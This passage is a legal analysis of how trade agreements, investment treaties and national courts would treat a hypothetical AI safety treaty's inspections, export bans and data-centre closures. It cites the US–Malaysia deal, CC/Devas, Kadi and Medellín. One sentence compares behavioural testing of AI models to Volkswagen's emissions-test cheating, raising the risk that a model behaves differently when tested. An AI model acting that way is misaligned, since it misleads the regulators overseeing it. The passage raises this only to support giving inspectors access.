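Both agreements generally require governments to let companies send data abroad for business, so A would need a justification for forbidding the developer to copy the weights out of a monitored data centre. The trans-Pacific agreement allows such a restriction if it serves a legitimate public policy objective, is not disguised protectionism and is no greater than the objective requires. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model should qualify as a legitimate objective, but a total ban on moving the weights might go further than necessary if another monitored site could receive them.

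Both agreements also restrict laws that require companies to keep their computers in the country where they do business. A can require the developer to use a monitored data centre, but it would be harder to require one within A's borders. The data rules do not stop A's regulator from sending its findings to the Technical Body, because they protect transfers by companies and do not cover information that a government holds.

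If the inspection breaks the source-code clause, A can still rely on the agreement's security exception. The exception in both agreements is wider than the GATT's because it does not list qualifying situations. It covers measures a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests or to fulfil its obligations concerning international peace and security. Those obligations need not arise under the UN Charter, as they must under the GATT. A could plausibly argue that an AI treaty written to prevent a threat to peace creates such obligations, and that C accepted the exception when it joined the trade agreement. This is probably A's best defence, although A must use it in good faith.

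### Trade secrets and oversight

Governments adopted these clauses because some countries had used access to their markets to obtain foreign technology. Chinese rules from 2014 and 2015, for example, would have required companies that sold computer equipment to banks to hand over source code, but the authorities suspended the rules after foreign protests. A company facing such a demand must either give up the market or risk competitors using its code. The law protects a trade secret only while it remains secret, so damages after a leak are a poor substitute for preventing one.

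This argument applies strongly to AI. A frontier developer's training code contains methods that cost a great deal to discover, and a copy fits on a small drive. Supporters of an AI treaty have a separate reason to keep the code confidential, because a leak could help another laboratory build the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent.

The objection to the clauses is that regulators may need the source code to find out whether anything is wrong. If they can demand it only for a specific investigation, they need grounds for suspicion before they can see the code that might provide those grounds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. A regulator that relies entirely on testing an AI model's behaviour runs a similar risk of being misled.

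Access to code would not remove that risk. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road, and training code shows how a developer trained a model but not everything the model learned. Still, the case for trade secrecy justifies strict limits on who sees the code and what they may do with it, but not keeping a confidential inspector out until after an accident.

The United States wrote strong source-code protection into the North American agreement, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for similar rules in the WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies.

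### The agreement among WTO members

The text those talks produced has no source-code clause and no general duty to allow data flows. Its supporters published it at Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 as part of the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). It mostly covers less contentious subjects, such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Because it does not restrict demands for source code, it needs no exception for inspectors, and A could read the developer's code before approving the training run without breaching the agreement.

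The agreement would not release A from stricter promises elsewhere. Nine of the governments behind it, including Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, also belong to the trans-Pacific agreement, and Article 14.17 still binds them. The restriction could also return, since Article 35 provides for a review within two years of the agreement's entry into force and allows further negotiations on issues left over from an earlier draft. Governments that want AI inspections would do well to ask for an express exception if source code comes up again.

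The agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, and the EU's counts once for each member state, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. In October, Switzerland's Federal Council opened a consultation on the agreement that runs until 28 January 2027. It described the agreement as covering 67 WTO members. The United States is not among them, although Kanth (2026) reported in *MC14* that it had pressed for the talks in 2017.

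Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, which its supporters could not obtain, so they arranged to apply it among themselves in the meantime. In July 2026 the Trade β Blog reported, in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, that the four governments were questioning the agreement's status at the WTO. The interim arrangements improve on the WTO's own procedure in one respect, because appeals go to arbitration and a losing government cannot block a ruling by appealing to a body with no judges.

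### What the United States asked of Malaysia

The United States returned to source-code protection in the bilateral deals it negotiated from 2025 on. USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions* lists ten signed agreements on reciprocal trade, with Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Indonesia, Ecuador and Jordan. The agreement with Malaysia, signed on 26 October 2025, shows how much such a deal can affect AI policy. The World Trade Institute's *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* gives its text.

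Article 3.4 forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to provide access to a technology, production process, source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. This is wider than the North American clause and probably covers model weights and unpublished training methods as proprietary knowledge, even though they are not source code. The article has the same exception for specific inspections, but the exception mentions only source code and algorithms, so a Malaysian inspector might have a right to see a model's code but not its weights. The United States makes no matching promise to Malaysian companies.

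Under Article 5.2, Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from filling the supply gaps those controls create. It must also cooperate to restrict dealings with companies on American blacklists. The text does not specify whether "in force" covers only the controls that existed at signing or also those adopted later. The second reading would commit Malaysia to follow rules that did not exist when it signed.

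Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". An AI safety treaty is probably not a digital trade agreement, and even if it were, Article 3.3 would only require consultation and would not let the United States block the treaty. If Malaysia signs a preferential economic agreement that threatens those interests, Article 5.3 lets the United States end its deal with Malaysia and restore its earlier tariff. A treaty that reserved AI chips for its parties might look preferential, but whether it meets the definition matters little in practice because either side can end the U.S.-Malaysia deal for any reason on 180 days' notice.

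In USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the American government presented the deal as a benefit to American innovators and a way to cooperate on export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry called it a defensive response to American tariffs and said it fully preserved the country's policy autonomy, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). That claim of full autonomy is hard to reconcile with Article 5.2. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that even the trade minister at the time acknowledged that the deal was lopsided.

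### Signed, but not in force

Malaysia has not ratified its deal with the US, which takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the deal was meant to reduce. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the deal "null and void", and his government retracted the statement and then confirmed it within two days, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. By July he was promising to consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

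Both governments still use the deal to bargain over tariffs. On 25 November the United States proposed extra tariffs of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods, and it is considering up to 25 per cent if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the deal unsatisfactory. Johari replied that total tariffs should not exceed the 19 per cent agreed in the deal, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The United States expects to set the final rates in early 2027.

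Other deals had also not taken effect in the first half of the year. In May, the Almond Board of California's *Trade Agreement Updates Tariffs* (2026) listed the deals with Argentina and Bangladesh as signed but not in force. Taiwan's deal, which matters most for chips, takes effect the day after both sides report that their internal procedures are complete, and Indonesia's takes effect 90 days after a similar exchange (Ringel and Crosswy, *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*, 2026). Thailand and the United States announced another agreement on 17 November in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement* (2026) but have not signed it.

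### If Malaysia joined an AI treaty

If the deal enters into force and Malaysia then joins an AI treaty that the United States has rejected, Malaysia could often comply with both sets of export rules. If the AI treaty forbids a sale that American law permits, Malaysia can refuse it, because aligning with American controls does not oblige anyone to sell. If American law forbids a sale to another treaty party, Malaysia can also refuse, as long as the treaty creates only a presumption of approval. The two obligations would conflict if the treaty guaranteed chips to parties that passed inspection and American law forbade the sale.

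Inspections are more likely to produce a direct conflict. The AI treaty could require Malaysia to examine the training code and weights of every large model before a run, including those of American companies, but Article 3.4 would forbid Malaysia to make such inspections a condition of doing business. The bilateral deal has no priority clause. It recognises both countries' WTO rights, including the right to protect essential security, but has no general security exception of its own for Malaysia to invoke.

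If Malaysia joined the AI treaty but the United States did not, the United States would keep its rights under the bilateral deal, and Malaysia would owe its treaty partners inspections that it had promised the United States not to carry out. If the United States also joined, a priority clause in the AI treaty would let Malaysia inspect American models as the treaty required.

No court or arbitrator would decide the question under the bilateral deal. If one government believes the other has broken the deal, Article 7.4 lets it act under its own domestic law, after consultations where practicable. The United States would probably raise tariffs. Malaysia could avoid the legal conflict by giving 180 days' notice of termination before the AI treaty took effect, but it would lose any tariff limit the deal still secured.

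Malaysia has no duty to follow Article 3.4 or Article 5.2 while the deal remains unratified. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not become a party. Joining an AI treaty would hardly defeat the object and purpose of a deal concerned mainly with tariffs, but the United States could still hold it against Malaysia when setting the new rates.

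## Foreign investors' claims for compensation

If State A and State C have an investment treaty with an arbitration clause, the owner of the data centre that State A closed can bring its own claim for damages. State A could keep the data centre closed and still owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What the owner has to prove

In most investment treaties, each state offers in advance to arbitrate with investors from the other state, and an investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. The investor usually has to notify the government first and then wait, often for six months, so that the two sides can try to settle. Each side then normally names one arbitrator, and a third presides.

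The owner must show that it is an investor from C with an investment in A. Tribunals usually interpret "investment" broadly. In *CC/Devas v. India*, a dispute over a cancelled satellite contract, India argued that the business had made only a "pre-investment" because it lacked an operating licence. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016), the arbitrators replied that the missing licence might affect the investment's value but not its existence. A data centre still waiting for approval under the AI treaty would probably count as an investment too.

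The owner must then prove that A broke a promise in the treaty. The expropriation clause in *CC/Devas* is typical. It allows a state to take an investment only for a public purpose, with due process, without discrimination and in return for compensation. The clause also covers measures with an equivalent effect, so the owner can bring a claim even if A has not taken ownership. Permanently barring the owner from using its building and chips would probably have that effect, but a three-month shutdown for an inspection probably would not.

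The other main promise is fair and equitable treatment. Tribunals ask whether the government acted arbitrarily, broke specific assurances, concealed its plans or denied the investor a fair procedure. An investor can win on this ground even if it has not lost its whole business. If A's ministers had invited the company to build the data centre and assured it that the AI treaty would not affect the project, a sudden closure would be hard to defend.

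### What the claim might be worth

The treaty in *CC/Devas* sets compensation for an expropriation at the investment's market value immediately before the taking, or before the plan became public if that was earlier. Without this rule, a government could announce a closure, wait for the price to collapse and pay the lower amount.

The valuation date and assumptions can matter as much as the legal ruling. In the invented example below, the owner values the data centre as if it could have kept operating without new limits. A argues that the AI treaty's monitoring rules would lawfully have reduced the centre's profits even if it had stayed open.

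| Invented figures | Owner's calculation | A's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Value before news of the closure | $600 million | $400 million |
| Less resale of the building and equipment | $150 million | $150 million |
| Loss | $450 million | $250 million |
| Simple interest at 5 per cent for four years | $90 million | $50 million |
| Total | $540 million | $300 million |

A's approach is sound in principle, because the owner should not receive profits that a lawful rule would have prevented it from earning. But A would have to prove how much the monitoring would have cost, and it could not reduce the value by assuming the closure that the owner is challenging.

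### The ordinary power to regulate

A would first argue that states may regulate dangerous activities without compensating everyone who loses money. Tribunals accept that a government does not expropriate a business merely by applying a reasonable, non-discriminatory rule in good faith to protect the public. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the arbitrators rejected a tobacco company's claim over strict rules on cigarette packaging, partly on this ground.

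A state may owe compensation even when it acts for a good purpose. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica had taken land for a national park, and the tribunal held that the environmental purpose did not affect the compensation due. This is compatible with the Uruguay case, because Uruguay restricted how a company sold its product, while Costa Rica took the property. A's closure falls somewhere between the two.

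A would have a good defence if it had banned all unmonitored clusters of AI chips and closed every data centre that refused inspection, but a poor one if it had let domestic companies keep running similar data centres under supervision while the investor from C had to close. The investor would also ask why A had closed the whole business, since the draft by Scher and colleagues requires only monitoring or, at most, switching off the chips.

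### Two rulings on one satellite contract

Some investment treaties also contain a security exception. Two cases against India show that the protection it gives depends heavily on its wording and on the government's records.

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, a company in Bangalore that planned to sell broadband and multimedia services. On 17 February 2011 the Cabinet Committee on Security decided to annul the contract. It cited the needs of the armed forces, but also those of railways, public utilities and society in general.

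That decision led to three arbitrations. Devas won $562.5 million from Antrix for breach of contract. Its Mauritian shareholders claimed against India under the India–Mauritius treaty, and Deutsche Telekom, which held about a fifth of Devas through a Singaporean subsidiary, claimed under the Germany–India treaty. A could likewise face separate claims from several shareholders in the data centre, each relying on a different treaty.

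The India–Mauritius treaty preserves a state's right to take any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". The *CC/Devas* tribunal held that India could not be the sole judge of whether it had met this condition, because the treaty did not expressly give it that power. But the tribunal gave India "a wide measure of deference" and did not require proof that annulling the contract was the only option.

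India still won only part of its case. A majority of the tribunal found that the decision was made partly for defence and partly for other public purposes. It estimated that security needs could justify taking no more than 60 per cent of the radio spectrum allotted to the investors. Taking the other 40 per cent was an expropriation, for which India had to pay compensation.

IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* explains that the arbitrator David Haigh dissented because he thought India's only settled aim had been to end the contract as cheaply as possible, so there was no security allocation to measure. The tribunal also found that India had breached the fair and equitable treatment standard by not telling the investors it had decided to annul the contract.

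The Germany–India treaty protects restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Interim Award* (2017), the Deutsche Telekom tribunal asked whether the annulment was principally targeted at security, whether it was objectively required to protect security, and whether India had reasonable alternatives more compatible with its treaty obligations.

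India failed this test completely. The committee had taken the spectrum from Devas without reserving it for the military, and ministries argued for almost four years about who should have it. The telecommunications department kept another part of the same band and auctioned it for commercial use in 2016. Officials had also worried that Devas had paid too little and that the deal might become a political scandal. The tribunal expressly declined to follow the 60/40 division.

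The stricter wording explains only part of the difference. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal also had uncensored passages from documents that the other arbitrators may not have seen, and it agreed with Haigh's reading of the evidence. In 2020 the two tribunals awarded about $111 million in damages to the Mauritian shareholders and $93 million to Deutsche Telekom, before interest.

A should therefore decide what the closure is for before ordering it, and record the reasons. If A closed the data centre on safety grounds and then sold the chips to a domestic AI company, it would repeat India's mistake. If a tribunal followed *CC/Devas* and found that security justified 60 per cent of the closure, compensation for the owner's hypothetical $450 million loss would fall to $180 million before interest.

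### What the American clause adds

Recent US investment treaties give governments more freedom. The treaties with Uruguay and Rwanda, quoted in the *CC/Devas* award, allow a state to apply "measures that it considers necessary" to protect its own essential security or to fulfil its obligations "with respect to the maintenance or restoration of international peace or security".

An AI treaty could arguably create such obligations, as it could under the similar exception in the digital trade agreements. When the US government explained earlier treaties with similar wording to the Senate, it gave duties under Chapter VII of the Charter as an example of these obligations. The drafters evidently had the Security Council in mind, but an example does not exclude other obligations. A would have a good argument if the AI treaty's parties had described it as a measure to keep the peace and the treaty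 required the closure.

The owner could still argue bad faith. It might also argue, as the investors did in *CC/Devas*, that the exception permits the closure but leaves the duty to pay in place. Both tribunals rejected that reading because, when a security exception is valid, the treaty's protections do not apply, including the right to compensation. Their conclusion fits the text, since the expropriation clause already lets a state take property if it pays, and the exception would add little if the state still had to pay.

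It would not protect A from liability for earlier conduct. The *CC/Devas* tribunal noted that a state cannot erase previous breaches by invoking security. If A had harassed the owner for a year before deciding that the data centre was dangerous, the owner could still claim for that year.

### Necessity

Many older investment treaties have no security exception. Under such a treaty, A could plead necessity, a defence in customary international law for a state that breaks an obligation in an extreme situation. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. The state must also not have contributed to the situation.

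Argentina relied on necessity as a defence after its economic collapse in 2001. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) rejected the defence, but the tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) accepted it for part of the same crisis.

The danger from AI does not fit the test well. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, which may be an excellent reason to regulate but is not a certainty. The International Law Commission's commentary is somewhat less strict, because it allows for scientific uncertainty if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

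A would have more trouble showing that closure was the only way to prevent the harm, because inspecting the data centre or switching off its chips might have worked. Even if the plea succeeded, A might still have to pay, because the Commission's rules leave open whether a state must compensate for losses caused by an act that necessity excuses.

### If the Security Council ordered the closure

If the Security Council ordered every UN member to close data centres like this one, an investment tribunal could consider Article 103 more easily than a WTO panel could. This is because many investment treaties, and the main convention on investment arbitration, direct tribunals to apply international law.

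Article 103 would protect the closure, but it would probably not cancel A's duty to pay compensation for it. The Council would require A to close the data centre, and the investment treaty would require A to compensate the owner for an expropriation. A can do both, so the two duties do not conflict even on the International Law Commission's broader definition, which covers rules that point to incompatible decisions.

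Compensation determines who bears the cost of a public policy, and there is no obvious reason why one company should bear all of it, although A could object that having to pay penalises governments for obeying the Council. The answer would change if A had promised to keep the data centre open, because A could not both keep that promise and obey the Council. It would also change if the Council froze the owner's assets and prohibited payments to it. A would then have to withhold the money while the freeze lasted, though it could still owe the debt.

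No published investment award appears to have decided whether Article 103 defeats a claim. The closest cases concern investors who had broken sanctions. The Council created the UN Compensation Commission to handle losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The Commission refused to pay for losses on transfers of goods and capital into Iraq that violated UN sanctions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *On the Role of UN Security Council Resolutions in International Commercial Arbitration*. By the same logic, an owner that kept its data centre running after a Council ban could not expect compensation for losing the illegal business. That logic does not apply to an owner whose business was lawful until the ban.

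*Bank Melli v. Bahrain* (2021) gives some idea of how arbitrators rank different sanctions. Bahrain had put Future Bank, a joint venture with two Iranian banks, under administration and accused it of systematic sanctions violations. According to IISD's *Bahrain found liable for indirect expropriation*, the tribunal treated only UN Security Council sanctions as fundamental rules of international law. It saw American and EU sanctions as serving the political aims of particular states.

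The bank's proven violations were not serious or systematic enough to defeat the claim. The law firm Rahman Ravelli puts the damages at €214 million, and the Hague Court of Appeal later upheld the award. A tribunal that took the same view would give a Council decision on AI much more weight than the export rules of a coalition that C had refused to join.

If A's treaty with C contained the American security clause, A would be better off relying on that clause than on Article 103. A Council order plainly creates an obligation concerning international peace, so the clause would both protect the closure and remove the duty to compensate.

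### Europe's attempt to override investment treaties

EU governments have already tried to defeat investment claims by arguing that another body of international rules, EU law, prevails over investment treaties between EU members. On this argument, an investor from one member state cannot take another member state to arbitration.

The main ruling arose from a 2012 award in which a tribunal sitting in Frankfurt ordered Slovakia to pay the Dutch insurer Achmea €22.1 million for restricting its profits from health insurance. Slovakia asked the German courts to annul the award, and they referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2018 that court held that the investment treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law, because arbitrators might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to the court as national judges can.

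The German courts then annulled the award. In 2020, 23 EU states agreed to terminate the investment treaties between them. They also cancelled the sunset clauses, which normally protect existing investments for ten or more years after a treaty ends. In 2021, the Court of Justice extended its reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral treaty that also had parties outside the EU.

After Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy, dozens of investors sued it under the Energy Charter Treaty. Spain argued that EU law took priority over the treaty, but most tribunals disagreed. They repeatedly held that their authority came from the treaty, which made no exception for claims by investors from one EU member against another member. In *Vattenfall v. Germany* (2018), the arbitrators also relied on the treaty's own priority clause, Article 16, which prevents parties from using another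 agreement to take away terms more favourable to investors. Spain's argument therefore conflicted with that clause.

*Green Power v. Spain* (2022) was the notable exception. Two Danish companies had brought their claim in Stockholm, so Swedish arbitration law applied, and EU law with it. The tribunal held that EU law took priority between Denmark and Spain and that Spain's offer to arbitrate was therefore invalid. Most other tribunals in the Spanish cases worked under the 1965 ICSID Convention, which created a World Bank centre for investment disputes. Those proceedings have no legal seat in any country, and later tribunals distinguished *Green Power* on that ground.

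### Collecting the money outside Europe

An investor that wins can try to enforce the award against the losing state's assets in other countries. Parties to the ICSID Convention must enforce the money owed under an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. Investors usually enforce other awards under the 1958 New York Convention, which lets courts refuse for listed reasons, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy.

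Courts outside the EU have generally refused to let EU law block this process. In 2018 a tribunal awarded more than €100 million to two investors in Spanish solar power. An English judge registered the award in 2021, and Spain applied to undo the registration, according to Disputes Magazine. The High Court refused in 2023, holding that EU rulings could not remove Britain's separate duties under the ICSID Convention. The UK Supreme Court rejected Spain's claim to immunity in March 2026.

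Australia's highest court rejected a similar claim to immunity in 2023, and its Federal Court recognised several awards against Spain in 2025. Switzerland's supreme court upheld another award in 2024. Also in 2024, an American appeals court ruled that investors could pursue Spain in US courts but left open whether those courts had to enforce the awards.

Recognition does not guarantee payment, because embassies and other public property usually remain immune from seizure. In March 2025 the European Commission also decided that paying the 2018 award would be illegal state aid and told Spain not to pay. Spain is therefore required to pay under the ICSID Convention but forbidden to pay under EU law, and the result depends on which court an investor asks.

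A party to an AI treaty could face the same situation. Courts in other treaty states might refuse to enforce an award over a closure the treaty required, but courts in C and other non-parties might still enforce it against A's assets in those countries.

The comparison with the EU is closest for an investor from B, the other party to the AI treaty. A and B, like Denmark and Spain, would have accepted both sets of obligations and agreed which came first. The European cases suggest that a general claim that the AI treaty takes priority might not be enough to stop B's investors from seeking compensation. A and B should expressly withdraw their consent to arbitrate over measures the AI treaty requires, and cancel any sunset clause that would keep that consent in force.

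The comparison does not apply to the owner from C, because C never accepted the AI treaty's priority. Even EU states, which share a court and decades of shared law, have failed to persuade most tribunals that their rules prevail among themselves. A would have a much weaker case against the owner from C. It could terminate its investment treaty with C, but a sunset clause would probably still protect the existing data centre.

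The two disputes also concern different questions. The European argument is mainly about whether a tribunal may hear a claim, and Spain did not need EU law to explain why it had cut subsidies. A's AI obligations would explain the closure, so A could cite them as evidence of a public purpose or in support of a security exception even if they did not affect the tribunal's jurisdiction.

### The dispute over Nexperia

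Investors may soon test these rules in the chip industry. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, saying it wanted to stop the company's Chinese chief executive from moving operations and intellectual property to China.

China responded by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which caused shortages for carmakers. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. It has not revoked the order, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

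In a separate case, a court in Amsterdam imposed emergency measures on Nexperia's management in October 2025. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that the court ordered an investigation in February 2026 and kept the measures in place.

Wingtech notified the Dutch government of a dispute under the China–Netherlands investment treaty on 15 October 2025, which started a six-month period for settlement. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* says that Wingtech had reportedly filed a notice of arbitration, but this was probably the notice of dispute. IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company still only intended to begin arbitration and was seeking about $8 billion. No tribunal has ruled on the claim.

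Wingtech has also sued in China. The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* notes that a court there cannot rule against the Dutch state but could impose remedies on Nexperia's Chinese business.

In an arbitration, the Netherlands could argue that it never took ownership of Nexperia and that an order suspended after seven weeks was not an expropriation. Wingtech might do better with a claim of unfair treatment, but it would have to show which losses the order caused, because China's export ban and the Amsterdam court's measures also harmed the business. Wingtech could also bring a claim over the court's measures, since a state is responsible for its courts, but it would have to prove that the judges themselves had treated it unfairly.

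State A's permanent closure would be easier to challenge as an expropriation, but the Dutch experience suggests that arbitration may not be A's most urgent problem. The Netherlands suspended its order after 50 days under pressure from China's export restrictions, whereas the treaty's settlement period alone lasts six months.

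## How national and regional courts treat Charter obligations

The manufacturer that lost the $1.5 billion chip order cannot bring a complaint to the WTO, and investment treaties do not normally protect a company against its own government. It would have to challenge the refused licence in State A's courts. Those courts get their authority from A's constitution and statutes, and many courts apply international law only as far as national law allows. A national court can therefore decline to apply an obligation even if it prevails between states under Article 103.

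In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change anyone's legal rights until Parliament legislates. At the other extreme, Article 94 of the Dutch constitution requires courts to disregard a national law that conflicts with a treaty or a resolution of an international institution, if the international rule binds all persons. A Security Council resolution that only instructs governments might not meet that condition. The United States falls between the two, and one of its appeals courts has decided the case most similar to a chip embargo.

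### Congress and Rhodesian chrome

Southern Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965. The following year the Security Council, with American support, ordered UN members to stop buying chrome and other major exports from the territory. President Lyndon Johnson made it a crime for Americans to break the embargo.

In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which prevented the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States imported it from communist ones. The Soviet Union had supplied 60 per cent of America's metallurgical chromite in 1970, so the amendment covered Rhodesian chrome. The Treasury then licensed companies to import Rhodesian chrome.

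In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), Charles Diggs, a member of Congress whom Rhodesia had refused to admit, sued along with several colleagues and Rhodesian exiles. The D.C. Circuit agreed that they had a sufficient interest to bring the case but rejected their claim. It found that Congress had knowingly acted in "blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings" and that the US Constitution allowed it to do so.

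The plaintiffs also argued that UN obligations had more force than an ordinary treaty, so Congress could escape them only by leaving the UN. The court rejected this in a footnote, finding no evidence that the United States had joined on all-or-nothing terms. In American courts, then, a later statute overrides a Charter obligation as it would any other treaty obligation.

The court acknowledged that the United States was still breaking international law. But GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, explained that the companies importing chrome were acting legally because American law took precedence over the UN resolution. The U.S. Congress' *To amend the United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1977) restored the embargo's full effect in March 1977 by letting the government enforce orders against Rhodesia despite any other law.

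### Treaty duties that need legislation

An American court may decline to enforce an international obligation because Congress has not passed a law to implement it. The police did not tell José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national later sentenced to death in Texas, that he had a right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and must review their convictions. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply.

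In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Medellín. The majority accepted that the International Court of Justice's judgment created an international obligation. But a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress implements it or it is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect without legislation. The majority read Article 94 of the Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, as a promise of future political action. It held that the president could not turn that promise into domestic law on his own, and Texas executed Medellín less than five months later.

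Article 25, in which members "agree to accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions, looks like the same kind of promise. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), an appeals court refused to let private plaintiffs enforce a Council resolution on Namibia, and the Supreme Court later quoted that decision with approval.

### An American exporter challenges the ban

If State A were the United States and the chip manufacturer asked an American court to overturn the refusal, the result would depend mostly on what Congress had done.

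| Basis for the refusal | Manufacturer's main argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI treaty that needs legislation, without any statute | The treaty is not domestic law | Manufacturer wins |
| An AI treaty and the existing export control statute | The refusal goes beyond the statute | Government wins |
| A binding Council decision and the UN Participation Act | The decision does not cover these chips | Government wins if the wording is clear |
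| Any of these, after Congress passes a law protecting the sale | The later statute prevails | Manufacturer wins |

The government would rarely have to rely on the treaty alone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict exports to fulfil "declared international obligations", and exempts most decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review. The manufacturer could still argue that the president had claimed a power Congress never gave him, as importers successfully did against the emergency tariffs in February 2026. Its argument would be weaker than theirs, because this act does authorize restrictions on exports.

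The UN Participation Act offers a second basis. As reproduced in OpenJurist's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, it lets the president apply measures that the Council has decided on under Article 41, "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". The Act does not cover an AI treaty or a Council recommendation. Despite that phrase, a later Congress can override an embargo, as it did to the Rhodesian embargo with the Byrd Amendment.

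The manufacturer could not rely on C's trade rights either. The 1994 US law that implements the WTO agreements bars private parties from challenging government action for violating them. EU courts also generally refuse to test EU measures against WTO rules. A national judge would therefore rarely have to resolve a conflict between an AI treaty and a trade agreement, and would usually ask only whether a domestic law authorised the ban.

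### Kadi and the European Union's court

European courts have mostly faced a different conflict, between Security Council sanctions and the rights of the people and companies they affect. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden, as associates of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The EU froze their funds through a regulation and did not show them the evidence. They asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, but a lower court refused, reasoning that the Charter prevailed over EU law and that the court could review the regulation only against peremptory norms.

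The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision on 3 September 2008. Its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), explains that the judges reviewed the EU regulation and not the Security Council resolution behind it. Annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. The court added in its judgment that the Charter lets UN members choose how to carry out resolutions in their own legal systems, so it does not rule out judicial review of the measures they adopt.

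The court found that the EU had violated Kadi's right to property and both applicants' rights to be heard and to effective judicial review. It held that the EU did not have to warn the applicants before the freeze, since they could have moved the money, but should have given them its reasons as soon as possible afterwards. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes. The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept him on its list. He won again in 2013 because the EU had not supported any of its allegations against him with adequate evidence.

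According to a case note in *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*, the 2008 judgment placed the EU's core rights above the Charter. That is accurate in EU courts, but the EU's member states still had a duty under Article 25 of the Charter to freeze the money. If the EU had not repaired its regulation, they would have had to break either the Charter or EU law.

The court accepted that EU law can let a member state depart from the common trade policy to honour certain older international obligations, but held that it does not allow departures from fundamental rights. A Security Council embargo on chips would therefore probably prevail over EU trade rules, while a company on a sanctions list would keep its right to be told the reasons for its listing and to challenge it in court.

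The embargo would justify only the restrictions it required. In *Centro-Com* (1997), an Italian company sold medical goods to Montenegro with the approval of the UN sanctions committee and an Italian export licence. Britain blocked payment from an account in London because the goods had not been exported from Britain. The EU's court held that trade rules generally prohibited this extra condition. If A belonged to the EU and blocked trade in chips that the Council's embargo did not cover, it could not expect the Charter to excuse the restriction.

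### How the human rights court avoids a conflict

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's court, enforces the European Convention on Human Rights in the Council of Europe's member states. Conflicts between the convention and UN Security Council resolutions recur in its case law, as De Koker (2016) notes, but the court has avoided deciding whether the convention or the UN Charter ranks higher.

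British forces in Iraq detained Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual British and Iraqi citizen, in October 2004 and held him for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that a UN Security Council resolution on Iraq displaced his right to liberty, and its highest court largely agreed. In *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it uses clear language. The resolution authorised British forces to protect security in Iraq but did not require indefinite detention without charge. The court therefore found no conflict for Article 103 to resolve and ruled against Britain.

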